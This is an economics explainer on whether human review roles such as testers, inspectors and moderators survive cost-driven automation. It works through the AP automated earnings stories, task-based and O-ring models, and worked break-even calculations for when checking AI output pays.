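# Whether human review and oversight jobs survive when firms automate to cut costs

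## What review roles are, and what would count as their survival

Firms employ some people mainly to find mistakes in work done by other people or by machines. These include software testers, factory inspectors, content moderators and safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars ready to take over. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work they check, cheap machine output leaves more to check, which may make a good checker more valuable. But checkers also cost money, and a firm that automates to save money may decide to cut their jobs next.

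The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, faced an early and fairly simple version of this choice. Its reporters used to write about 300 articles a quarter on company earnings, doing the calculations by hand. In July 2014 AP began to generate these articles with software from the company Automated Insights. At first people checked every article, AP's managing editor, Lou Ferrara, said in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. Five reporters worked on the tests, comparing the automated text with each company's press release and looking for everything from spelling mistakes to wrong calculations, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. In October 2014 AP dropped this step and sent the articles straight to its customers, and output reached 3,700 a quarter.

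If AP had kept the check at five minutes an article, its staff would have spent about 308 hours a quarter on it, compared with 25 hours for the original 300 articles. Automation increased the possible demand for checking twelvefold, and AP chose to do none of it before publication.

The choice seems to have worked. AP editor Philana Patterson told White (*Automated earnings stories multiply*) that the tests had turned up a fair number of errors, but that mistakes had since become rare and the automated articles had far fewer than the handwritten ones. Poynter (2015) reported, from the software supplier's press release, that AP cut no jobs because of the change. These accounts all come from AP or its supplier, and none gives an error count.

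Some checking continued in other forms. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, describes experienced editors building the software's templates, and journalists watching for and correcting errors in published articles. AP kept the jobs but stopped having someone read each article before publication, so whether review "survived" there depends on which of these one counts.

### Dedicated roles and review inside other jobs

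A review role is a job whose main task is to check work done by others or by machines and to stop, correct or report what is wrong. In the United States, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires drug manufacturers to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. A companion rule, *Production record review*, requires the same unit to review and approve all production records.

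Far more checking happens in jobs whose main purpose is something else. Programmers read colleagues' code between writing their own, and editors correct figures while improving the prose. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) lists checking among the ordinary duties of two clerical occupations. Accounting clerks identify discrepancies, and inventory clerks verify that stock meets specifications. Neither occupation has "reviewer" in its title, so employment statistics will not show how much reviewing these clerks do.

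The two arrangements give a firm different reasons to cut. Removing a dedicated reviewer saves a salary, and that saving is easy to see in a budget. Dropping a check from somebody's wider job saves minutes, which matter only if that person has more useful work to do, as Ferrara believed AP's reporters did. A check of this kind can also disappear without a layoff or an announcement.

Automating a checking task can help one worker and hurt another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives proofreading as an example. Software that proofreads relieves a professor of a chore that requires less skill than the rest of the job, which frees time for research. But proofreading is skilled work for an editorial assistant, so the same software removes part of what the employer was paying for.

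### Why firms pay for review

The obvious reason for a firm to employ reviewers is to catch errors before they reach customers, because errors usually cost more after that. How much the firm should spend on review depends on how common errors are, how many the reviewers catch and how much harm each would do.

Review may also make people more careful because they know somebody will look, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of some of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, and it made the students less punctual whatever the penalties. Deterrence also needs a worker with pay or a job to lose. A program that fills in earnings templates has neither, so this part of a reviewer's value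 shrinks when a machine takes over the writing.

Some firms review because a customer's contract or the law requires it, as with the drug makers. Such a requirement can keep a reviewer employed even where software finds more errors, though it may not ensure that the reviewer does much.

Finally, a firm may want someone answerable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a growing share of human work to consist of checking what machines produce and accepting liability for it. In a less flattering version of the job, which can look the same from outside, a person is kept near an automated system, has little control over it, and takes the blame when it fails.

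### The task-based model

Most economists who study automation now start from a task-based model, in which production is a set of tasks and the firm assigns each one to workers or machines according to cost. A job is a bundle of these tasks. Machines rarely take over the whole bundle at once, so the model draws attention to the tasks left for the worker.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane applied this approach to computers. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made people more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving new problems or persuading others. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, they found that labour moved from routine to nonroutine tasks, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

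By their definition, some checking is routine and some is not. They give monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line as an example of routine work, but they expected demand to rise for tasks such as "responding to discrepancies." Many review roles contain both kinds of work, since a reviewer has to notice that something is off and then work out what it means and what to do about it. Computers of that period could take over much of the noticing, where a fixed rule was enough, and leave the rest to a person.

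In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as examples of things a computer could not be programmed to do. Machines now do both. Autor and Thompson explain that modern AI learns from examples, so nobody needs to write down the rules. A reviewer's work is therefore no longer safe from automation merely because nobody can say exactly how they do it.

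*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) offers a useful comparison of the costs of using a person or AI for a single task inside a firm. The cost of a person includes pay, skill and the risk of mistakes, absence or resignation. The cost of AI includes a fixed sum for development, spread over every use, plus running costs and the risk of unreliable output, legal trouble or a damaged reputation. The firm picks whichever total is lower, so it may choose a person even when an AI system can do the task.

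Whether a firm keeps a human reviewer can depend heavily on volume, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person checks a report for $4, and the errors they miss cost the firm another $1 a report on average. Checking software costs $6,000 a quarter to maintain and $0.50 a report to run, and the errors it misses cost $2 a report. At 300 reports a quarter, the software costs $22.50 a report and the person $5, so the person keeps the work. The two cost the same at 2,400 reports, and at 3,700 the software costs about $4.12 a report while the person still costs $5. In the basic version of the model, the firm gives the whole task to the cheaper option, so a firm that grows slowly past 2,400 reports may replace the person quite suddenly.

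The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model in papers from 2018 and 2019 to study how automation affects total demand for labour. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a displacement effect, in which people lose work because machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect works in the other direction. Production becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more labour for the tasks that machines have not taken. Automation can also lead to new tasks that suit people better, which economists call reinstatement. According to NBER, labour's share of output always falls when firms automate, but the demand for labour may rise or fall.

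All of these appear in the AP case. The software displaced the reporters' calculating and typing. Because articles became cheaper to produce, AP published twelve times as many, and someone could in principle have checked each one. Building and maintaining the templates was new work.

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a task that somebody or something has to do, and ask who should do it. Review differs from most tasks because a firm can choose to go without it, as well as choosing between a person and software. An earnings article cannot appear unless a person or a machine writes it, but it can appear unchecked.

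### Complements and substitutes

A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input improves or becomes cheaper, while a substitute becomes less valuable. For a taxi driver, satellite navigation is a substitute for knowing the streets and a complement to being able to drive, since a competent driver new to a city can now find any address in it. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that the result was lower wages but many more drivers.

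When checking complements production work, it can become more valuable as AI increases the amount of that work. Suppose output is the square root of a product, the amount of production work times the amount of checking, so that 100 units of each give an output of 100. One more unit of checking then adds about half a unit of output. If AI raises production work to 400 units and checking stays at 100, output rises to 200, and one more unit of checking adds about one unit, twice as much as before, even though the checkers are no more skilled. This is a simple case of the formula that Autor and colleagues used in 2003, with checking in place of nonroutine work.

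Catalini and colleagues make the strongest recent case that human checking is a complement to AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. Verification therefore comes to limit how much useful output the economy gets. But they do not conclude that firms will hire enough verifiers. They expect many firms to release unverified work, because a firm can gain by doing so when other people bear much of the harm.

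Their argument also depends on people remaining better at verification, or at least on AI checkers being untrustworthy. Catalini and colleagues think AI checkers will tend to share the blind spots of the AI they check. If they are wrong about some kind of work, a human reviewer there becomes a substitute for a cheap machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes knowledge work shifting from producing content to verifying it. It also cites earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues to say that AI makes human judgment more valuable in some tasks and less valuable in others.

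Developers have some influence over whether AI replaces people or works with them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testing AI alone against a person alone steers research towards AI that replaces people, and they propose testing people and AI as teams.

### Five outcomes and three measurements

After a firm automates the work under review, the review role can grow, stay as it was, become part of another job, pass to AI, or become nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but reviewers have too little time, information or authority to change outcomes. Measuring the number of people in the role, the human hours spent on each item, and the reviewers' power to stop work helps to tell these outcomes apart.

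| Outcome | People in the role | Human hours per item | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | More | Up or down, depending on volume | Stays with the reviewer |
| Is kept | About the same | Down if volume rises | Stays with the reviewer |
| Is folded into another job | Fewer, often none | Above zero, spread over other staff | Moves to those staff |
| Is handed to AI | Fewer, often none | Close to zero | Moves to software and whoever configures it |
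| Becomes nominal | Often unchanged | Often too low for a real check | On paper only |

Headcount is the easiest of these to obtain, but it can mislead. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk who both lost routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson argue that software took over the simpler parts of the accounting job and left the difficult problems, which fewer people could solve. In the inventory job, it took over the skilled parts and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do. They concede that accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that employers needed fewer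 of them. Under either explanation, the jobs in a review occupation may get better as it shrinks or worse as it grows, so pay is worth recording alongside headcount.

When volume changes, hours per item can fall even if headcount rises. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who together work 5,000 hours a quarter and check 10,000 reports, spending half an hour on each. AI then raises the number of reports to 100,000. If the firm keeps all ten reviewers, each report gets three minutes. If it doubles the team, each report gets six minutes, a fifth of the original time, even though employment in the role has doubled. That may be enough if the reports contain fewer errors or the reviewers have better tools. Finding out requires the catch rate, the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds and gets corrected.

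Hours per item also distinguish two outcomes that look the same in a list of job titles. When a firm eliminates its testing jobs, programmers or software may take over the testing, and only a record of how the remaining staff spend their time will show which.

The power to stop work is the hardest to measure, and the one that shows when review is only nominal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that a person can be present in a process without controlling it. A job description may grant the power while a deadline or a manager takes it away, so a better measure is how often reviewers have held something back and how often someone overruled them. A year without a stop could mean that reviewers lack the power or that the work was good. A firm can find out which by planting known errors and checking whether any get through.

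The law can give reviewers strong authority without setting how many there must be or how much time they get. The US rules for drug makers give the quality control unit authority to reject a product, and require written procedures and adequate laboratories. But the section that creates the unit sets no minimum staffing or time per batch.

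## When a check is worth its cost to the firm

The US drug rules require review but let manufacturers decide how many reviewers to employ. Many firms have even more freedom, so how much they check depends largely on what checking saves them.

A simple model shows how AI can change that amount. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, though several papers from 2026 contain similar rules. Suppose a firm produces reports and a reviewer can check each one before it goes out. Let e be the share of reports that contain an error before the check, d the catch rate, and c the cost of a check. L is the firm's loss from each escaped error, meaning an error that passes every check and reaches the customer or the public. Checking a report removes an error with probability e × d, and each removal saves L, so the firm gains by checking when

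e × d × L > c

If 4% of reports contain an error, the reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500, a check saves $14 on average. It costs $8, so the firm keeps it. The check breaks even at an error rate of c / (d × L), which here is $8 / (0.7 × $500), or about 2.3%. Below that rate, the firm loses money on the average check.

The model leaves out a lot. L includes only harm to the firm. The model also assumes that one bad report does not spoil the others, although it can when the qualities of several tasks multiply. Finally, the catch rate stays constant as errors become rarer, whereas real reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

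### Error rate, volume and stakes

Suppose the firm produces 12,000 reports a quarter and checking each one takes ten minutes. The checks take 2,000 hours, which requires four reviewers working 500 hours each. AI then takes over the writing, and output triples to 36,000 reports.

| Case | Error rate | Loss per escaped error | Reports a quarter | Value of a check | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
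| Before AI | 4% | $500 | 12,000 | $14 | 4 |
| AI halves the error rate | 2% | $500 | 36,000 | $7 | 0 |
| AI raises the error rate | 6% | $500 | 36,000 | $21 | 12 |
| AI halves the error rate, but each error costs twice as much | 2% | $1,000 | 36,000 | $14 | 12 |

When AI halves the error rate, a check saves $7 but costs $8. The firm would lose $1 on each check, and checking more reports would increase the total loss. When AI raises the error rate to 6%, each check saves $21, and three times as many reports require three times as many reviewers. More volume therefore increases demand for human review only when each check saves more than it costs, whether the job is called "review" or "oversight".

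The cost of a check can matter as much as the error rate. If a better tool lets reviewers check a report in five minutes for $4, checking pays again at the 2% error rate, and the firm needs six reviewers instead of none. At the 6% error rate, the firm needs six reviewers instead of twelve. A tool that speeds up checking can therefore save review jobs in one firm and eliminate them in another.

Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, expect the cost of checking to rise when people have to wait longer to learn whether the work was good, and when experts who can judge it become scarcer. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, argues that this cost determines whether AI is worth using at all. According to the paper, a tool saves money even if people review everything it produces, provided that checking is much cheaper than producing, as it is when software copies fields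 from a form. In work that depends on judgment, checking may cost nearly as much as deciding, and the saving disappears. A firm that has already bought the tool for such work can recover its saving only by checking less.

Reviewers may also be hard to hire quickly. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a limited number of people reviewing a backlog of AI drafts. Each check delays other work, so reviewers become more selective, although they still check more drafts when errors are costlier or review works better. If a check in the example holds up other reports at a cost of $14, its full cost rises to $22, and the firm would skip it even at an error rate of 6%. Until the firm hires more people, a rise in volume can therefore reduce the share of work checked.

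### False alarms

Reviewers sometimes stop or change reports that had nothing wrong with them. If they do this to a share f of the correct reports, and each false alarm costs F, the rule becomes

e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × F > c

Suppose f is 2% and F is $100, mostly for time spent investigating. False alarms then cost $1.92 for each report checked, which lowers the value of a check from $14 to $12.08. This cost hardly changes as AI makes fewer errors, but the benefit of checking shrinks. About 59% of the reviewer's objections are right when 4% of reports contain errors, 42% when 2% do, and only 15% when 0.5% do. As the reports improve, a manager who hears mostly mistaken objections may wrongly conclude that the reviewer has become worse.

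A false alarm does more damage if the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes this risk in a rule for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. Review is worth its cost only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the machine is right and r is the probability of an error after review. In the example, a reviewer who made one correct report in 80 wrong would cancel the whole gain from checking.

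Lonkar therefore does not accept that having a reviewer is evidence of safety. Lonkar wants firms to count separately the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change for no reason, and the unclear cases they pass on to someone else. The paper is theoretical and reports no such counts.

### Spending less time on each item

The simple rule gives an answer of all or nothing, because every check takes the same time and every report carries the same risk. In practice, a reviewer can read faster when errors are rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the first few minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. With k as the average time needed to find an error that is there, R as the time needed to repair it, and L now also in minutes, the best checking time is

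k × ln(e / e*), where e* = k / (L − R)

Below the error rate e*, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and leaving it takes up 600 minutes later, which puts e* at about 0.85%. By this formula, the reviewer should spend 7.8 minutes on each item when the error rate is 4%, and 4.3 minutes when it is 2%. If volume tripled as the error rate fell from 4% to 2%, total checking hours would rise by about two thirds. Under the simple rule, the same fall in errors removed every reviewer. The difference depends on whether a shorter check is still useful.

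A reviewer who follows the formula stops once the remaining chance of an error has fallen to 0.85%, whether it began at 4% or at 20%. Better AI therefore reduces the time spent on checking but does not reduce escaped errors, until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. This exact result depends on how quickly a search finds errors. When Lijo tried other search patterns, the share of escaped errors drifted as the AI improved.

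A reviewer loses more by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per item, but loses 33.5 minutes once the cost of the extra missed errors is included. One who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested one AI model following stated costs, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

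### Sampling

A firm needs to know its error rate before it can stop checking, and measuring that rate requires people to check. Lijo calculates that if a careful audit of k drafts finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/k. Showing that the rate is below 0.85% therefore takes 352 drafts in a row without an error.

The report-writing firm has a higher break-even rate, 2.3%, so it would need only 130 clean reports. If its true error rate is 2%, it would be right to stop checking, but it has only about a 7% chance of finding 130 clean reports in a row. A firm this close to the break-even rate needs a much larger sample, with some errors in it, to find out whether its error rate is above or below break-even.

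Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on what the firm counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write them up. The share of notes with a flagged problem rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. A stricter standard adds many small errors that cost little, so e and L have to refer to the same kind of error. A firm that combines the higher error rate with the loss from a serious mistake will pay for far too much checking.

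After a firm stops checking every report, it may go on checking a random sample to detect changes in the error rate, even though each check costs more than it saves. If a check costs $8 and saves $7, checking 2% of the firm's 36,000 quarterly reports loses $720 a quarter. If the error rate then rises to 6% and nobody notices, the firm forgoes a net gain of $13 on each unchecked report, or more than $450,000 a quarter. The sample should make the rise clear, because reviewers would expect to find about 30 errors in it instead of 10.

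Sampling keeps a check on the process but preserves very few jobs. The firm used to employ four reviewers, and those 720 checks take 120 hours, about a quarter of one reviewer's time.

A firm with many kinds of output must also decide where to sample. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to spend a fixed budget for human answers when AI predictions are reliable for some questions and poor for others. For each question, they define a difficulty A, which is the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. If w is the importance of the question and c the cost of one human answer, the best number of human answers is proportional to

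√(w × A / c)

A question four times as difficult as another should therefore get twice as many human answers, other things being equal. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the algorithm estimates them as the answers arrive. It starts with a few answers to each question, then repeatedly buys the answer likely to reduce the total error most per dollar, giving some extra weight to questions it has little information about.

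In simulations with 100 questions, this method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The survey questions differed less in difficulty, so an equal split was closer to the best split. Ye and colleagues designed the method to estimate averages, such as the share of customer-service calls that went badly. A firm can use it to find where its AI is unreliable, but it does not stop a particular wrong answer from reaching a customer.

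### Checking only the risky items

To stop individual errors, a firm can look for signs that a report is likely to be wrong. Suppose AI has cut the average error rate to 2%, but software can identify a riskier fifth of the reports, with an error rate of 7%, leaving a rate of 0.75% in the rest. Checking a risky report is worth $24.50, and checking any other is worth about $2.60. The firm should check only the risky fifth, which is 7,200 of its 36,000 reports. That takes 1,200 hours, or 2.4 reviewers, whereas a rule that treated all reports alike would have left the firm with no reviewers.

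The saving depends on how well the warning signs identify decisions that need review. An AI system's confidence score can serve as one sign, but it may be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that raises or lowers the threshold for review as decisions come in. It keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen limit even if the scores are poor, but poor scores mean people must review more decisions. The guarantee assumes that the human auditor is always right. If the limit is 10% and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, 37% of all errors can still get through.

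A similar loss appears in a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In its main case, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they correct 64% of detectable errors. One flag in five is false, and the AI cannot detect some types of error at all. Combining the flags with ordinary review of other cases makes the result less dependent on the AI. A firm that sends its reviewers only flagged items loses that protection and will not learn from their work what the software misses.

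### Partial automation

Checking also consists of several tasks, and a firm can give some of them to software. In the basic model of Banerjee and colleagues, each task goes entirely to whichever of the two is cheaper. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, explain why a firm might divide a single task instead. Their cost equation, slightly condensed, is

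total cost = (1 − δ × r) × W + K

W is the cost of having people do the whole task, and K is the cost of the AI. δ is the share of the work that AI could do in principle, and r is the fraction of that share it does at the accuracy the firm chooses. A more accurate system raises both r and K, but K rises more and more steeply as accuracy approaches the level at which the firm would no longer need people for the task.

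Suppose a firm spends $400,000 a year on inspectors, and AI could in principle do 60% of their work. One system costs $60,000 and does half of that 60%, so the firm's total cost falls to $340,000. A better system costs $250,000 and does all of it, for a total of $410,000. The firm buys the cheaper system and keeps 70% of its inspectors' hours. But if ten similar firms share the cost of each system, each firm's total becomes $286,000 with the cheaper system and $185,000 with the better one. They will choose the better one, and the inspectors will keep 40% of their hours.

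Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 US work tasks that depend partly on sight. They trained image-recognition models to see how accuracy rises with data and computing power, and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations about how often workers make mistakes. If each firm had to build its own systems, it would be worth automating 10.8% of the visual work in these tasks, measured by pay, with 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. If one system could serve the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6%, including 95.8% through full automation.

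The paper concludes that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but in its own results this depends heavily on firms not sharing systems. AI companies already sell general-purpose models to many firms at a price per use, which moves some tasks towards the shared case. The paper's survey dates from late 2023. Its model also assumes a fixed amount of work, so it cannot show whether cheaper production creates more to check.

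Airport security screening is review work, and in this model it has the largest automatable share of any occupation when systems are shared across an industry group. That share is 24% of working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Screeners examine X-ray images and look for signs of tampering, which means sorting what they see into a small number of categories. Zoologists may have to tell more than 250 species apart, and about 6% of their time could be automated, all of it through partial automation. Screening is more exposed in this model because its judgments are more standard.

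### When reviewers earn more than they could elsewhere

Most of the cost of a check is somebody's pay, and that pay may be higher than the person could earn in another job. Economists call the excess a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to the task-based model. Once a machine can do a task, a firm automates it if

w × μ / ψ_L ≥ 1 / (q × ψ_K)

The left side is the cost of having a worker produce one unit of the task. It depends on the worker's base wage w, productivity ψ_L, and the rent multiplier μ, which is 1 if there is no rent. The right side is the cost of using a machine, which depends on the machine's price 1/q and productivity ψ_K. A higher μ makes automation more attractive to the firm without making the machine any better.

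Suppose the $8 cost of the check is all pay, and the reviewer earns 35% more than the going wage elsewhere. Ten minutes of the reviewer's time would be worth about $5.93 in another job. Software that checks equally well for $7 saves the firm $1, but it uses $7 of resources to free time worth $5.93. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this inefficient automation. Their model assumes that either a person or a machine does the task, but the same arithmetic applies when a firm drops a check altogether. A check that saves $7 is not worth $8 to the firm, even though the reviewer's time would produce only $5.93 elsewhere.

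To test the idea, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 demographic groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. In groups more exposed to automation, wages fell most in the upper part of each group's pay range, except at the very top, as the model predicts when people lose jobs with high rents. Exposed workers also moved out of jobs that people seldom quit, which suggests that the lost jobs were desirable and that their high pay did not just compensate for unpleasant work. On average, the lost jobs paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives, with estimates ranging from 19% to about 45% depending on the method. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this targeting of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told MIT News (Dizikes, 2026).

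The research did not cover review jobs separately, so we can only judge whether they fit by looking at what creates rents. Some of the causes seem likely to apply. Licensing rules and union contracts can raise inspectors' pay. Employers may also pay extra when they cannot easily observe effort, so that workers have more to lose if they are caught slacking. Review is a good candidate for this kind of pay because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one until an error gets through.

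Other well-paid reviewers earn no rent in this sense. An expert code reviewer may have a scarce skill that other firms would pay just as much for, and a moderator may be paid extra for looking at disturbing material. The firm still has a strong reason to automate both jobs, because both are expensive. But in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, replacing people in unpleasant work is efficient, while replacing them to avoid paying a rent can waste resources. Two of their measures, how often workers quit and how much pay they lose when they have to find another job, would help to distinguish these cases for any group of reviewers.

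## O-ring models: when one failure spoils the whole output

The rule for valuing a check treats each error as a separate loss. But in some work, one bad step ruins the good steps around it, so a reviewer who catches the error saves them all. Economists describe such work with O-ring models, which seem at first to imply that reviewers' jobs are secure.

### Kremer's model

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a launch in cold weather caused its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, to malfunction. The shuttle had thousands of other components, and their quality could not make up for the failure of this one. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. A product requires n tasks, each with a quality q between 0 and 1, and expected output is

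k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α governs how much capital adds to output, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Quality is the average share of the product's full value that survives the task. A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in 20 or one who takes 5% off the value of every product.

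Because the qualities multiply, better work on one task raises the return to better work on the others. If a perfect product is worth $1,000 and takes two tasks, raising the quality of one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $50 when the other's quality is 0.5, but $95 when it is 0.95. Firms with reliable workers will therefore pay the most for another reliable worker. Kremer also calculates that if quality halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the return to improving quality in each of the remaining tasks.

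In a variant of the model, workers do the tasks in order and can spot a defective item before anyone wastes more work on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure. If their work was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The most reliable workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work.

A final reviewer's job differs from Rembrandt's because a reviewer who misses an error usually leaves the product no worse than it was, whereas Rembrandt could ruin a good painting. In Kremer's variant, spotting a defect also costs nothing, so no firm has to decide whether to pay an inspector.

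### What happens when a machine takes some of the tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explain the model in its simplest form. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds an amount a to its quality. With the time split evenly, output is

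(a × h / n)^n

The firm can then rent machines that do k of the tasks at quality θ. The worker divides the same hours among the remaining tasks, and output becomes

θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Comparing the two shows that automation raises output when

θ > (a × h / n) × (1 − k/n)^((n − k)/k)

The last factor is less than 1, so a machine can be worse than the worker at the tasks it takes over and still raise output. If it takes over one task out of four, it needs only 42% of the worker's quality, because the worker can spend the freed time doing the other three tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

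An invented example shows how their main results follow. A worker has eight hours a day for four tasks, and each hour spent on a task raises its quality by 0.25, up to a maximum of 1. Perfect output is worth $1,000 a day. A machine does one of the tasks at a quality of 0.9 and costs $300 a day.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of output | Value minus machine costs |
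|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | $63 | $63 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.67 | $267 | −$33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | $810 | $210 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.00 | $729 | −$171 |

A manager who considered each task separately would buy no machines, because the first costs $300 and adds only $204 of output. But the second adds $543, because the worker can then do both remaining tasks perfectly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that evaluating tasks one at a time is incomplete, since automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

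For the same reason, firms may adopt machines in bundles even when the technology improves gradually. In the example, the firm buys no machines while their quality is below about 0.81, and two once it rises above that. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result based on how people learn. Workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that the machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little, and automating the rest adds more. This may apply to programmers who review code well because they also write it.

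Gans and Goldfarb also find that labour income can rise when a firm automates only some tasks. If the worker in the example left an hour early, the firm would lose about $26 of output with no machines and $190 with two. The machines make the worker's time more valuable, which gives the firm a reason to pay more for it. Based on such results, Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, a blog post about the paper, predicts that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

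But higher pay for each worker does not guarantee more jobs. Imas and Shukla describe a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten, and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. Employment grows only if a lower price increases sales by a larger percentage than productivity rose.

As Imas and Shukla present the model, every task makes part of the product, and none consists of finding and correcting mistakes made in another. Gans and Goldfarb do not mention inspection in their summary of the results either. Their focus mechanism is also weaker where work is already reliable. The formula lets quality grow in proportion to time, but if quality is the chance of doing a task correctly, a worker who succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from extra hours.

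### Adding a reviewer to the model

Many people nevertheless infer from arguments like these that reviewers are safe, because checking becomes the bottleneck and grows more valuable as the other tasks improve. Catalini and colleagues, whose model makes verification the limit on useful output, expect earnings to move from producing work to verifying and insuring it. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) asks whether it is right to equate a bottleneck with rising scarcity.

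To test the inference, we have to add review to the model, a step that goes beyond both Kremer and Gans and Goldfarb. Let q be the chance that a step succeeds, and d the catch rate of a reviewer who checks it. If corrections always work and the reviewer never spoils good output, quality after review is

Q = q + (1 − q) × d

Within a step, review substitutes for good work. It adds (1 − q) × d, which shrinks as the step becomes more reliable and reaches zero if the step never fails.

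Now let R be the combined quality of all the other steps and V the value of a perfect product. The reviewer adds

V × R × (1 − q) × d

This amount grows with R, because correcting a product's only fault saves the whole product, while correcting one of four faults saves very little. Review at one step therefore complements good work at the others.

The two effects differ greatly in size. For example, in a process with ten steps, each 95% reliable, a reviewer who checks only the last step and catches 80% of its failures raises the share of good products by 2.5 percentage points. If AI makes the other nine steps 99.9% reliable, the reviewer's gain rises to 4.0 points. If AI makes only the last step that reliable, the gain falls to 0.05 points. If AI makes all ten steps that reliable, the gain is 0.08 points, about a thirtieth of the original 2.5.

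Because R cannot exceed 1, better work on the other steps can raise the reviewer's contribution by at most about 60% in this example, but better work on the step under review can reduce it to almost nothing. A reviewer contributes most when checking a step that remains unreliable in a process where everything else works well.

### Ten steps and one final reviewer

Many reviewers check a finished product instead of a single step, so an improvement in any of the ten steps leaves them less to catch. The figures below use the same 80% catch rate.

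| Reliability of each step | Good products without review | Good products with review | Added by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 92.0% | 32 points |
| 99% | 90.4% | 98.1% | 7.6 points |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.8 points |

When each step succeeds 95% of the time, it looks fairly reliable on its own, but two in five products come out bad, and the reviewer rescues most of them. People tend to have this situation in mind when they call review a bottleneck. When each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, an equally good reviewer adds only a fortieth as much value.

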